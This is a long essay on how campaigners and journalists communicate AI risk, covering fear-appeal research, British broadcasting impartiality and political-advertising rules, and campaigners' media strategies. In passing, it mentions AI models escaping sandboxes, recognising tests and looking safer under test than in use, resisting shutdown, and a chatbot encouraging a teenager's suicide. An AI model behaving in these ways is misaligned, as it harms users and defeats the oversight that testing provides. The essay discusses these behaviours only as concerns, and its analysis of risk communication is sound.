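The argument depends most on its last premise, that pressure over everyday harms can lead to policies that reduce the gravest risks. Suppose parents are angry about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to take his own life, and a government responds by requiring companies to test their models before release. A tester checking for this harm might pose as an unhappy fourteen-year-old over hundreds of conversations, while one checking for catastrophic risks would see whether the model can break out of a sandbox or help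 somebody make a weapon. The tests are different, but one law could give a regulator the power to demand both, the staff to run them and the right to delay a release.

The same anger could produce an age limit and parental controls, after which newspapers and ministers move on. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this could happen. They compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one policy agenda, but they don't claim that AI will go the same way.

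Jobs scored highest of the subjects in the message test, but concern about them leads least directly to the policies the researchers want. People who fear losing their jobs may want retraining, better redundancy pay or a tax on automation, none of which would require a company to check whether it can control its model. The subject of children scored slightly lower, but the laws that protect children are closer to those that would reduce catastrophic risks.

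Campaigners argue about this too. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement that takes up everybody's complaints could end up dropping existential risk, the one issue it should be about. He also worries that a badly run movement would waste experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that turn up will shape the law.

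Polls suggest that campaigners may not need to frighten people into supporting safeguards. Participants in the Engagious groups backed all six proposed policies, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, American voters preferred compulsory review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and politicians can safely ignore a popular policy that doesn't affect how people vote. Talking about everyday harms could make voters care more, but probably only if campaigners name the general safeguard from the start. Otherwise, a parent who has spent a year demanding age checks has no particular reason to demand independent audits once the age checks arrive.

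### Fear and what people can do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's attitudes or behaviour by stressing the harm that will come to them if they ignore it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a study of warnings about alcohol, explains the most widely used theory of how such messages work. Frightened people may try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends, or they may try to control their fear, for instance by deciding that the message is exaggerated. Which they do depends largely on efficacy, their belief that something can be done about the danger and that they can do it.

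A warning about cloned voices can easily include a step that people believe they can take and believe will help. For example, families can agree on a password, which takes a minute and makes it harder for a stranger to pose as a grandson. A warning about extinction usually can't include such a step, because although anyone can write to an MP, many people will doubt that a letter does much to stop a company in California.

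*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in 248 separate samples. The experiments compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour. On average, the group that saw the frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.29). This means that the average person in that group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

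| Type of fear appeal | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| With a statement about what people can do | 0.43 |
| Without one | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stresses how bad the harm is and that it could happen to you | 0.39 |
| Stresses only how bad the harm is | 0.23 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 |

Fear appeals without an efficacy statement still worked, but only about half as well as those with one. Raising the fear from moderate to high made no detectable difference, though this result came from only 21 samples, and the true effect could be a modest gain or a modest loss. Even so, it gives campaigners little support for making a frightening message more frightening.

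Warnings about extinction do badly on most rows of this table. They emphasize how bad the harm is, but often contain little about the listener's own risk and seldom include anything the listener can do. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, a campaigning group, told Transformer that the task is less to convince people that superintelligence is bad than "that they can make a difference". The experiments broadly support him. They also suggest asking for one specific action, such as emailing an MP before a vote, instead of a general commitment to stay vigilant.

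The claim that people push away reminders of death comes from terror management theory, which holds that thoughts of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions on the same data and found support for none of them. Among messages tested on the same day, those that used the word "death" did have a smaller average effect than the rest (0.16 against 0.34), which is a hint in the theory's favour. But both effects were positive, so reminders of death may weaken a message without making people reject it.

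None of this applies directly to radio coverage of AI. Participants were 23 years old on average, two-thirds were women, and 202 of the samples concerned health. Laboratory volunteers also sit through the whole message, whereas a radio listener can turn it off. Even in health, scholars still disagree about whether fear works. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics, including Kok and colleagues, say that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in rare cases.

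Attitudes also change more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study fear made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

A frightening message can also backfire even if such messages don't on average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children made people more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the 2015 analysis, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills to change would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors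 after all* (2015).

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it draws attention away in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British.

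The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the quality of the writing similar across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

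The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. That concern rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

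*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the result, notes that Hoes had announced it with the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom". If she was biased, it was against those who fear extinction. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

The experiments show that five headlines do not displace readers' other worries, but they cannot show what happens in newsrooms, ministries or foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and says that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open. If a bulletin has room for only one AI item, an editor who picks a scientist's warning about extinction may drop a local story about scams, even though listeners would have worried about both.

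Even where AI's current harms are neglected, the distraction argument requires evidence that talk of extinction caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues against it step by step. In response to the claim that such talk feeds hype and investment, for example, it offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then set off the fear.

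### Alarm, explanation and hope

Campaigners who believe that AI could kill everyone have two strong reasons to say so plainly: honesty and the size of the harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means, on average, 80 million deaths. Machine-learning researchers in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

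Blunt talk can also persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The views of people who knew least about the subject changed most. But this audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction and began with a median estimate of 50%, so it was very different from a breakfast show's audience.

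It is hard to decide what "full strength" means. A campaigner can describe the worst outcome without softening it and still be honest that most experts think it unlikely. "Everyone will die" may be the speaker's sincere opinion, but a listener could easily take it for the view of the field. Some people also fear that extreme language will lead to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk. Transformer points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to similar attacks on oil executives. One arrest cannot show whether extreme language leads to violence, but it is a good reason to avoid talk of burning down laboratories. Sherman had lost his job at another organisation over such a remark.

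Those who favour a full-strength message say that anything milder misleads. Sherman himself complicates this, since his main concern is extinction but he believes in taking "side roads" through the subjects of children and data centres. He could reply that these harms are real and that nobody has to list every worry in one interview. That seems fair as long as the campaigner cares about those subjects and answers truthfully when asked about extinction. Otherwise the audience may feel tricked when it finds out, and reporters can find out easily because Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy.

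Other people think experts should explain the danger and let listeners decide for themselves, roughly as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit tried to do in interviews with Czech newspapers and broadcasters. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes helping people understand a risk from getting them to change their behaviour. Explaining a risk fits a journalist's job better than trying to change behaviour, and news coverage could include much more explanation. Betts found that most references to AI risks in New Zealand articles did not explain how the risk arises. Explaining also helps a speaker keep the audience's trust if the next warning turns out to be wrong.

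Yet understanding may not change what people do or support. The same guide uses "inform people about AI risk" as its example of a goal too vague to be useful, because it specifies neither an audience nor an action. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information knew more about European Union rules, but that this did not directly make them support regulation. Their support depended more on whether they thought existing rules went far enough. Explanation is also never quite neutral. A scientist who spends three minutes explaining how models recognise that they are being tested has decided that this matters more than scams, and a very calm voice can suggest that there is nothing to worry about.

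Explaining the risks can also create false balance, where two views are presented as equally well supported when they are not. On climate change, broadcasters could go by what nearly all climate scientists thought. AI experts disagree about extinction, so a programme that invites only one camp misleads its audience. But giving one guest from each camp equal time could leave listeners thinking the chance is 50%, far above the researchers' median estimate of 5%. A presenter who lets a sceptic dismiss the risk as science fiction makes the opposite mistake. Stating the range of estimates in the introduction would help more than adding another guest.

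One reason to present AI's benefits alongside its risks is that AI has both. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people thought AI's benefits were more likely than its existential risks, so a campaigner who mentions only danger may sound out of touch to someone who has just used a phone to translate a menu. A hopeful item may also keep listeners who avoid news because it lowers their mood. According to *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, an analysis of 93 studies found that messages about preventing infectious disease worked better when they stressed what people gain by acting rather than what they lose by not acting.

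That last finding is easy to misuse, because it is about health messages that praise a precaution, such as "the vaccine keeps you well". The equivalent for AI would be "proper testing will give you medical software you can trust". The evidence is weaker for messages that praise the technology itself, such as "AI will cure cancer". Participants in the Engagious groups did not believe many of the miraculous claims about health, food and the economy in an optimistic script. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 32% of American voters agreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created and that developing it is a moral duty, while 31% disagreed.

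Neither test is quite fair to those who stress benefits, because Engagious was looking for the best case for safeguards and Andreessen's statement is an extreme example of heated optimism. A nurse describing software that found a tumour might do much better. But health care is a risky subject too, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans are divided over AI's effect on it.

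Pairing benefits with risks can itself create a false balance. A presenter who gives a minute each to a tumour found last week and to the possibility of extinction has not weighed an actual event against a possible one. If more than half of broadcast coverage is already alarmist, as Be Broadcast reported, people who stress benefits can reasonably ask why the rare cheerful item needs a warning. Whether it does depends on what the item leaves out. A hospital that promotes its chatbot without mentioning the receptionists it plans to replace misleads listeners, much as a campaigner would by talking about children while hiding a fear of extinction.

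## Who controls the message: campaigners and editorial freedom

The hospital and the scientist can each choose a subject and a tone, but a journalist decides how much of either reaches the audience. Editorial freedom is journalists' power to choose stories, angles, words and headlines without direction from sources or funders. It frustrates campaigners of every view, but it is also partly why they want the coverage.

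Campaigners want people to hear about AI in a particular tone, but a message tends to become less credible as campaigners gain control over it. News coverage persuades people partly because they know the journalist doesn't work for the campaigner. If campaigners try to set the tone of coverage, journalists may stop calling them, or the audience may notice and discount what it hears.

### How far control costs credibility

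Most campaigners care about tone, but a few would accept almost any coverage because they think the public mainly needs to hear about the subject. Those few lose little by letting journalists set the tone.

The evidence that independence persuades people is indirect. In a 2025 consultation, Ofcom argued that impartiality rules build trust in broadcast news, while newspapers and social media are often partial. Yet in Ofcom's 2026 survey, readers trusted printed newspapers about as much as viewers trusted broadcast television. Readers may not mind a newspaper having opinions as long as nobody outside it has paid for them. Trust ratings can't settle this, and a better test would be to show people the same message about AI as an advertisement and as a news report, then compare the effects.

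Advertising can also persuade people who know who paid for it. Lord Bingham, a British judge quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Animal Defenders International v. The United Kingdom* (2013), feared that rich groups could win acceptance for their ideas "by dint of constant repetition". A campaigner with enough money might therefore not need much credibility, but few campaigners have that much money. The animal rights group in that case gave evidence that businesses spend more on advertising in a day than non-governmental organisations do in a year.

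Shutting journalists out can do a campaigner more harm than letting them in. *Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022) describes an example from a Blackpool hotel for effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Arepo invited a reporter from *The Economist*, then withdrew the invitation on a friend's advice. The reporter came anyway, and the hotel turned him away at the door. He wrote that no resident was keen to talk, and in his last paragraph he quoted a local hotelier swearing about the noise. Arepo thinks the refusal left the reporter short of material and probably annoyed him, though he might have used the quote even if he had been let in.

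A source can also lose access to a publication by insisting on a smaller demand, such as quote approval, which means clearing particular quotations before they appear. Some publications forbid it, according to *How to Talk to Journalists*, a guide by a reporter who covers AI.

Sometimes, though, a journalist improves the message. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, had long put off writing a short account of why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Grace (2026) writes in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* that she was "thrilled" with the podcast version of her case by Ben Bradford, a journalist at the American public broadcaster NPR. But Bradford had 39 minutes, and Grace had already worked out the argument. A breakfast presenter with three minutes and a one-page briefing is much more likely to get the argument wrong.

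### From advertisement to tip

The routes below run from the one that gives campaigners the most control to the one that gives them the least.

| Route | Who sets the words | Who sets the headline or introduction | Who sets the angle | Who sets the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Campaigner | Campaigner | Campaigner | Campaigner |
| Op-ed | Campaigner, with an editor's cuts | Editor | Campaigner, if the editor accepts the article | Editor |
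| Live interview | Guest, in reply to the presenter | Producer or presenter | Presenter, though the guest can shift it | Producer |
| Recorded interview | Guest, but the journalist picks the extracts | Editor | Journalist | Editor |
| Background briefing | Journalist | Editor | Journalist, perhaps influenced by the briefing | Editor |
| Tip | Journalist | Editor | Journalist | Editor, once the journalist has confirmed it |

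A Dutch group has used op-eds to tell newspaper readers about existential risk. In an op-ed, campaigners make their own argument and a newspaper chooses to print it, but readers still know that the writer wants something.

Live interviews weaken the trade-off between control and credibility. Nobody can cut the guest's words before they go out, and listeners can hear a presenter they trust testing the answers. But the guest can't take anything back and has only seconds to respond to an unexpected question.

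Politicians handle this with a technique that the reporter's guide summarises as address, bridge, communicate and develop. Suppose the presenter asks the scientist from the breakfast programme whether chatbots are lying to their testers. The scientist could address the question by saying that nobody programmed the chatbots to cheat, then bridge to the main point with "what matters for patients is this". The scientist could then communicate the message, perhaps that a chatbot can look safer in a test than it is in use, and develop it by describing one test and its result.

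The technique works only if the guest actually answers the question first. Listeners have heard many politicians skip that step, and a scientist who does the same loses the credibility that made the interview worthwhile. The guide calls the technique too uncooperative for an ordinary conversation with a reporter.

A source may give a forty-minute recorded interview, see one sentence in print, and be disappointed by it even if it is accurate. In the discussion below Arepo's essay, a member of an effective altruism group in Seattle recalls speaking to a reporter who was supposedly writing about young philanthropists. The reporter asked whether opera outreach mattered more than malaria nets. The article correctly reported that the member thought it did not, but the member felt the quotation sounded stupid. Others in the discussion thought it came across well.

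Sources can reduce this risk by choosing no more than three points beforehand and finding a simple comparison for each. They can also ask the reporter what the angle is, who else is contributing and when the article will appear. Clearing up misunderstandings during the call is worthwhile because journalists and editors dislike making corrections after publication.

Background briefings and tips give a campaigner no say over a story's wording, but they can change what it is about. In a CNN report on a suicide, a single anonymous quotation from a former OpenAI employee connected the death to broader concerns about AI safety. Briefings can also prevent mistakes by explaining things like how companies train a model. London's Science Media Centre, for example, puts general reporters who need this kind of help in touch with scientists.

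Campaigners can gain some control over timing with an embargo, a journalist's promise not to publish before an agreed date and time. They can also offer one outlet the story first, often thirty minutes to two hours before the others. A reporter may need an editor's permission to accept an embargo, so a campaigner should get a clear yes before sending the report.

### Agreeing terms before the conversation

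Sources can limit how a reporter uses their words, but only if the reporter agrees before they speak. Until then, everything is on the record. Suppose a tester at an AI company wants to tell a reporter that managers cut a safety test short. The terms would usually have these effects:

| Term | What the reporter may publish | How it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The words and the speaker's name | "They cut the test short," said Jane Smith, who tests models at the company. |
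| On background | The information, with an agreed description of the source | Managers cut the test short, according to a person with direct knowledge of it. |
| Deep background | The information, without tying it to a person or organisation | Managers are said to have cut the test short. |
| Off the record | Nothing from the conversation itself | Nothing, unless the reporter confirms it elsewhere. |

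People use these terms loosely. Many who ask to speak off the record actually want the reporter to quote them anonymously. The guide therefore advises avoiding the jargon and settling who the article will cite as its source and whether it will quote or paraphrase.

A source's condition applies only if the reporter accepts it. In 2025 Lindsey Halligan, an American federal prosecutor, told a reporter that messages she had already sent were off the record, and the reporter published them. A source who reveals something by mistake can ask to change the terms afterwards, but the reporter can refuse.

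The exact description of an anonymous source matters too. "A person familiar with the matter" protects the tester well but gives readers little information. "A researcher who took part in the test" is more convincing, but if only four people took part, the managers will soon work out who spoke. The agreement covers only what the reporter publishes, so a source who doesn't want the reporter to mention the conversation to anyone needs to ask for that separately.

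Journalists keep these agreements mainly to protect their reputations, since a reporter who breaks them soon runs out of sources. The terms matter most to employees who have something to lose by talking. Someone explaining published research rarely needs this protection and will be more convincing on the record.

### What British broadcasters have to balance

A newspaper reporter and a source can agree whatever terms they like, but a British broadcaster must also follow the Broadcasting Code. Ofcom's (2019) version requires broadcasters to report all news with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality. Baxter (2023), then Ofcom's director of standards, explained that the impartiality duty also covers other programmes when they deal with political or industrial controversy or current public policy.

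Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time, because impartiality only has to suit the subject and the programme. Ofcom (2017), in guidance it has since reissued, told them they need not include an alternative viewpoint in every news story. They can also achieve balance across a series of linked programmes.

A twenty-second report of the scientist's finding would therefore not need a rival scientist. A national talk programme on whether Parliament should ban superintelligence would need a range of views, because that is a question of public policy. A single interview could move from findings to policy if the scientist explained the test results and then called for a law. A careful presenter will then put the other side's case or bring in someone who can. The rule for discussion programmes on local radio is looser, requiring only that a station not give undue prominence to one set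 of views across its output.

Campaigners can't avoid the impartiality rules by finding a sympathetic presenter. In 2023, two Conservative MPs who presented a programme on GB News interviewed Jeremy Hunt, the Conservative chancellor, about his upcoming budget. The Desk reported that Ofcom found the programme had not included a wide enough range of views. Politicians may still present current affairs programmes outside election periods, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but the impartiality rules also apply to them.

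These rules exist partly to restrain campaigners. When Ofcom was first drafting the code, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents complained that small but noisy groups often got too much unchallenged airtime. Ofcom replied that due impartiality would be enough to stop single-issue lobby groups from getting disproportionate coverage.

But the rules can also help a small group. A producer who has booked a technology minister to praise AI needs somebody to question the minister, and one who has booked ControlAI needs somebody who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Campaigners on either side can offer themselves as that second guest. They can also make a producer's job easier by suggesting a good opponent.

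Newspapers have no duty to be impartial. A newspaper can campaign for an AI law on its front page, but a broadcaster can't use its programmes to promote its own opinion on public policy. According to the House of Lords Library, Ofcom does not regulate online-only radio, so the broadcasting rules don't apply there. Parliament has, however, legislated to extend impartiality requirements to the largest on-demand services through the *Tier 1 standards code*.

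People disagree about how strictly Ofcom enforces the code. Good Law Project (2026), a campaign group, took the regulator to court over its handling of impartiality complaints. In November 2025, Ofcom had withdrawn 11 decisions on the group's complaints and agreed to consider them again. In March 2026, it began investigating one of the programmes. A campaigner who faces a one-sided presenter can complain, but a ruling months later won't reach everyone who heard the programme.

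### Why British campaigners can't buy airtime for a law

British law bans political advertising on television and radio, so most AI campaigns can't avoid facing an opponent by buying a broadcast advertisement. Under section 321 of the Communications Act 2003, an advertisement is political if a body with wholly or mainly political aims places it, if it pursues a political end, or if it is connected with an industrial dispute. Political ends include changing the law in any country, influencing government policy, and influencing public opinion on a matter of public controversy in the UK.

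ControlAI almost certainly couldn't buy a radio advertisement asking listeners to support a ban on superintelligence. Inviting them to "find out more about AI" instead probably wouldn't help, because whether an advertisement is legal also depends on the advertiser's aims. A charity could probably advertise a family password as a defence against cloned voices, since opposing voice fraud is uncontroversial. OpenAI can advertise ChatGPT, but it can't use a television advertisement to argue for lighter regulation.

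The law exempts public service advertisements by government departments, so ministers can promote AI training on commercial radio. People who stress AI's benefits also often have a product or course to advertise, which gives them an advantage over critics. Lord Scott, another judge in the animal rights case, warned that the ban could stop a group from replying to commercial advertisements that offended its principles. A company can advertise a chatbot companion for lonely people during a phone-in, but a group that wants the law to restrict such products can't buy the next slot to reply.

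Even a request for information can count as political. CCP, a Christian organisation, wanted to run a radio advertisement asking listeners for data about how employers treated Christians, so that it could inform public debate. According to Inforrm (2013), a blog on media law, the reasoning was that informing public debate was itself a political aim. A trade union could well face the same difficulty if it used a radio advertisement to collect stories of workers losing their jobs to AI.

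Radio stations must send doubtful advertisements for central clearance, according to Clearcast's *Political and Controversial Matters*. Clearcast, which checks television advertisements, may ask the advertiser to take legal advice first. That expense may be enough to make a small group look for other ways to reach the public.

The main challenge to the ban came from Animal Defenders International, an animal rights group. In 2005 it wanted to show a 20-second television advertisement with a girl in chains in a cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same cage. According to the High Court judgment published by The National Archives, the clearance body found the content acceptable but refused the advertisement because the group's aims were mainly political and it was not a registered charity. The High Court ruled against the group, as did the House of Lords, unanimously.

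In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that rich organisations could otherwise buy enough airtime to distort public debate. It thought that exempting campaign groups would not work, because a wealthy body could set up dozens of them and have each buy its own slots. It also stressed that the group could still take part in discussion programmes, advertise in print, online and on posters, and set up a charitable arm to broadcast advertisements on non-political matters.

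Lewis, a legal scholar, criticised the court for using the slimmest possible majority to depart from its own recent decisions. The group had argued that the ban made little sense when the rich could still dominate other powerful media. The majority answered that online information lacked the impact of broadcasting because people choose what they look at. That answer is weaker now that more British adults get news online than from television, although television and radio still reach most of them.

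In the United States, broadcasters can sell airtime to groups that want to change the law, and they have had no general duty to air opposing views on controversial issues since regulators abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987. An American campaign could therefore buy advertisements for an AI bill in a senator's home state the week before a vote, and AI companies could respond by buying ten times as many. Baroness Hale, who heard the British case, had this kind of spending in mind when she called American political advertising "an elephant in the room".

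A British AI campaign can pay to put its political message in newspapers, on posters and online, but it can't buy airtime for it. To be heard on air, it has to persuade broadcasters to include it, and it needs speakers who can defend their position when someone disagrees.

### Explaining AI risk in Czech

In *Talking publicly about AI risk* (2023), Jan Kulveit describes how he came to speak about AI in the Czech media. Over about a year, he talked to newspapers, public radio, national television and popular podcasts. He tried to explain the risk and answer questions instead of pressing for a particular policy, because he thought ordinary people could understand much of the danger if they gave it enough attention.

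Kulveit sometimes explained a large problem by describing a smaller, more familiar version of it. When an interviewer asked why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous system, he compared it to the New York Stock Exchange. In theory someone could close the exchange for good, but in practice too many people would defend it. If businesses and governments came to depend on an AI system in the same way, switching it off could become just as hard. People can follow the comparison without technical knowledge or having to imagine a malicious robot. However, it explains only how people might protect a system, and does not cover a system that itself resists being switched off.

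Kulveit also avoided describing one catastrophe in detail. He expected listeners to look for a way to prevent that catastrophe and then conclude that they had solved the problem. Instead he asked them to imagine human history as a chimpanzee might see it. A chimpanzee doesn't understand what happens when a tranquilliser dart hits it, and people might understand as little about what a much more intelligent system was doing to them.

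He preferred talking about humanity losing control of its future to telling parents that their children would die. He thought frightened people find it harder to see a problem clearly. He also worried that a popular belief in doom would be hard to direct, because believers would welcome higher estimates of the danger and might not recognise a solution.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had argued that people could control AI much as they raise children and regulate companies. Kulveit told readers that this argument rested on everyday comparisons they could judge for themselves, and that hearing it from an executive at Facebook's parent company made him more worried. His explanation helped readers understand why experts disagree, but he was also attacking an opponent.

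Kulveit lists machine translations of three of the headlines that followed. One warned that people might not notice the moment when they could no longer switch AI off. Another said that human influence on decisions might gradually fall to zero. Both match what he was trying to say. The third combined his chimpanzees with a scientist's warning that AI was more likely than nuclear war to destroy us.

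That headline may fairly reflect his opinion, since he could believe that AI is the greater danger and still prefer to talk about losing control. But anyone who read only the headline got a prediction of destruction without the explanation he had worked on. His care mostly affected the text of the interviews, which many newspaper readers never reach.

Kulveit had some advantages that most campaigners lack. He turned down most requests, which was easier because journalists already knew him. Czech public radio's website, iROZHLAS, had reported his comments on Covid-19 when he was a researcher at Oxford. He also thought Czech was a safe language to experiment in, because a mistake or a misleading phrase would seldom spread to other countries.

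Later coverage on iROZHLAS moved from explanation to policy. In one item, Kulveit said people would have to regulate AI for things to turn out well, but feared the will to do so would come only after a disaster. In another, he hoped humanity could agree to slow the growth of AI models, and the philosopher David Černý replied that this was unrealistic. A public broadcaster has good reason to include someone who disagrees when an expert recommends a policy.

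When a reader asked what the interviews had achieved, Kulveit said public debate seemed slightly saner, but he was a biased judge and the effect was hard to measure. His group did get a steady flow of offers to collaborate. Another reader questioned the message itself, arguing that many people already feel powerless and may not care if the powerful lose control too. This could be a serious problem on a general programme, where a listener who feels ignored by politicians, employers and banks might ask what "we" would be losing.

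Some campaigners think this kind of restraint does harm. Nate Soares (So8res), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should say what they believe about AI's dangers "loudly and often". He says listeners react badly to speakers who seem ashamed of their worries, and take speakers more seriously when they treat the danger as obvious. Soares bases this on his own conversations, but it is useful advice for a live interview, where a guest's manner is one of the few things the presenter doesn't control. Kulveit could follow it without changing his message, since a speaker can be calm and still sound sure.

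### Whether to accept every invitation

For years, the effective altruism movement took an even more cautious approach than Kulveit's. In 2017 its main coordinating body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, set out its "fidelity model". The centre argued that the movement's ideas were subtle and that journalists tended to simplify them, so members should usually avoid the media unless they were well prepared and confident that an outlet would report the ideas accurately. *Alignment is hard, communicating that is harder* describes a similar consensus against speaking bluntly to the wider public about AI.

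Arepo objected that the centre had offered little evidence for this policy beyond anecdotes. If supporters stay silent, critics will supply a larger share of the coverage. Simplified ideas can also do good. Looser versions of the philosopher Peter Singer's demanding argument about the treatment of animals helped create the animal rights movement and persuaded many people to eat less meat. Relying on a few approved speakers had also tied effective altruism's reputation to theirs. One of them was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

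Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, replied that "don't talk to journalists" was a healthy norm, like not smoking. He said that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the movement regretted it, because reporters had twisted their words. Others described good experiences, including a fair radio interview in London in 2018, and Habryka accepted that he had probably heard more about the bad ones.

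By then the policy was changing. During 2022 several of the movement's organisations hired communications advisers and began looking for success stories to offer journalists. Arepo suggested first trying a more open approach in languages with few speakers, as Kulveit was already doing.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and journalists suddenly wanted to talk about AI risk. In the pseudonymous post *Keep Making AI Safety News*, RedFishBlueFish (2023) argued that campaigners should say yes to any coverage, because news cycles are short and staying in the news mattered much more than choosing words carefully. The post's model was Pete Buttigieg, who became nationally known as the mayor of a small American city by accepting interviews almost everywhere.

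There is a reasonable case for this. People who know nothing about a subject will forget most of the details, and one bad interview among fifty probably does little damage. Psychologists have also found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before. But if presenters keep introducing campaigners as cranks, repetition may make that more believable too.

Ben Pace, who also works on LessWrong, answered that he would rather speak the truth than get coverage. RedFishBlueFish replied that being imprecise is not the same as being untruthful. Pace's better point was that interviewers push guests towards familiar roles, such as the enemy of the AI companies, and that guests need to concentrate to avoid saying things they don't believe. Pace also feared that careless publicity would turn AI risk into a party-political argument, as had happened with global warming.

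Other critics worried that audiences would hear that AI is powerful but miss the warning about its dangers. They pointed out that people who were worried about AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which then built some of the most capable systems. This objection was stronger in early 2023 than it is now, because most investors already know that AI is powerful.

Neither side had good evidence. Someone who regrets an interview doesn't know how the article would have turned out without it. One participant in the discussion of Arepo's essay half-jokingly proposed tossing a coin to decide whether to accept each request, then comparing the articles. Buttigieg's example is weak evidence too, because a candidate for president gains from being well known, while someone known for a wild remark about extinction may make the subject harder for the next speaker.

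A campaigner deciding whether to take part can consider whether the story will go ahead without them. If a station has already scheduled a phone-in on AI and jobs, refusing to appear only gives the time to other guests. If a feature depends on one researcher's cooperation, refusing may stop it altogether, so the researcher is in a stronger position to ask about the angle and suggest a better-informed reporter, perhaps one in an externally funded post. The format also matters. An expert who freezes under hostile questions might refuse a live debate but offer the producer an hour's briefing and the name of a colleague who enjoys debating.

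## Outside money for AI journalism

A newspaper that can't afford a reporter who understands AI may accept one whose salary somebody else pays. Suppose a regional paper has twelve reporters, none of whom covers AI, and a foundation pays for a thirteenth who does. The editor still chooses and edits every story, but the newsroom now has somebody who reads the research, needs AI stories to fill the week and argues for them at the morning meeting. This increases the paper's AI coverage even though the funder hasn't requested any articles.

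Critics reply that the funder has still influenced what the paper covers. Donors who worry about the dangers of advanced AI pay for many of these reporting posts, while AI companies mostly pay newsrooms to use AI. Both usually promise a firewall, a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about content. In 2025, OpenAI complained to the American broadcaster NBC News about a reporter in one of these posts, and the dispute showed that a firewall leaves many questions unsettled.

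### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, pays for reporters to cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, each fellow takes a three-month course on AI and journalism, then spends nine months as a reporter in a newsroom, which may be extended by a year. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city, and senior fellows earn $115,000 to $135,000. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

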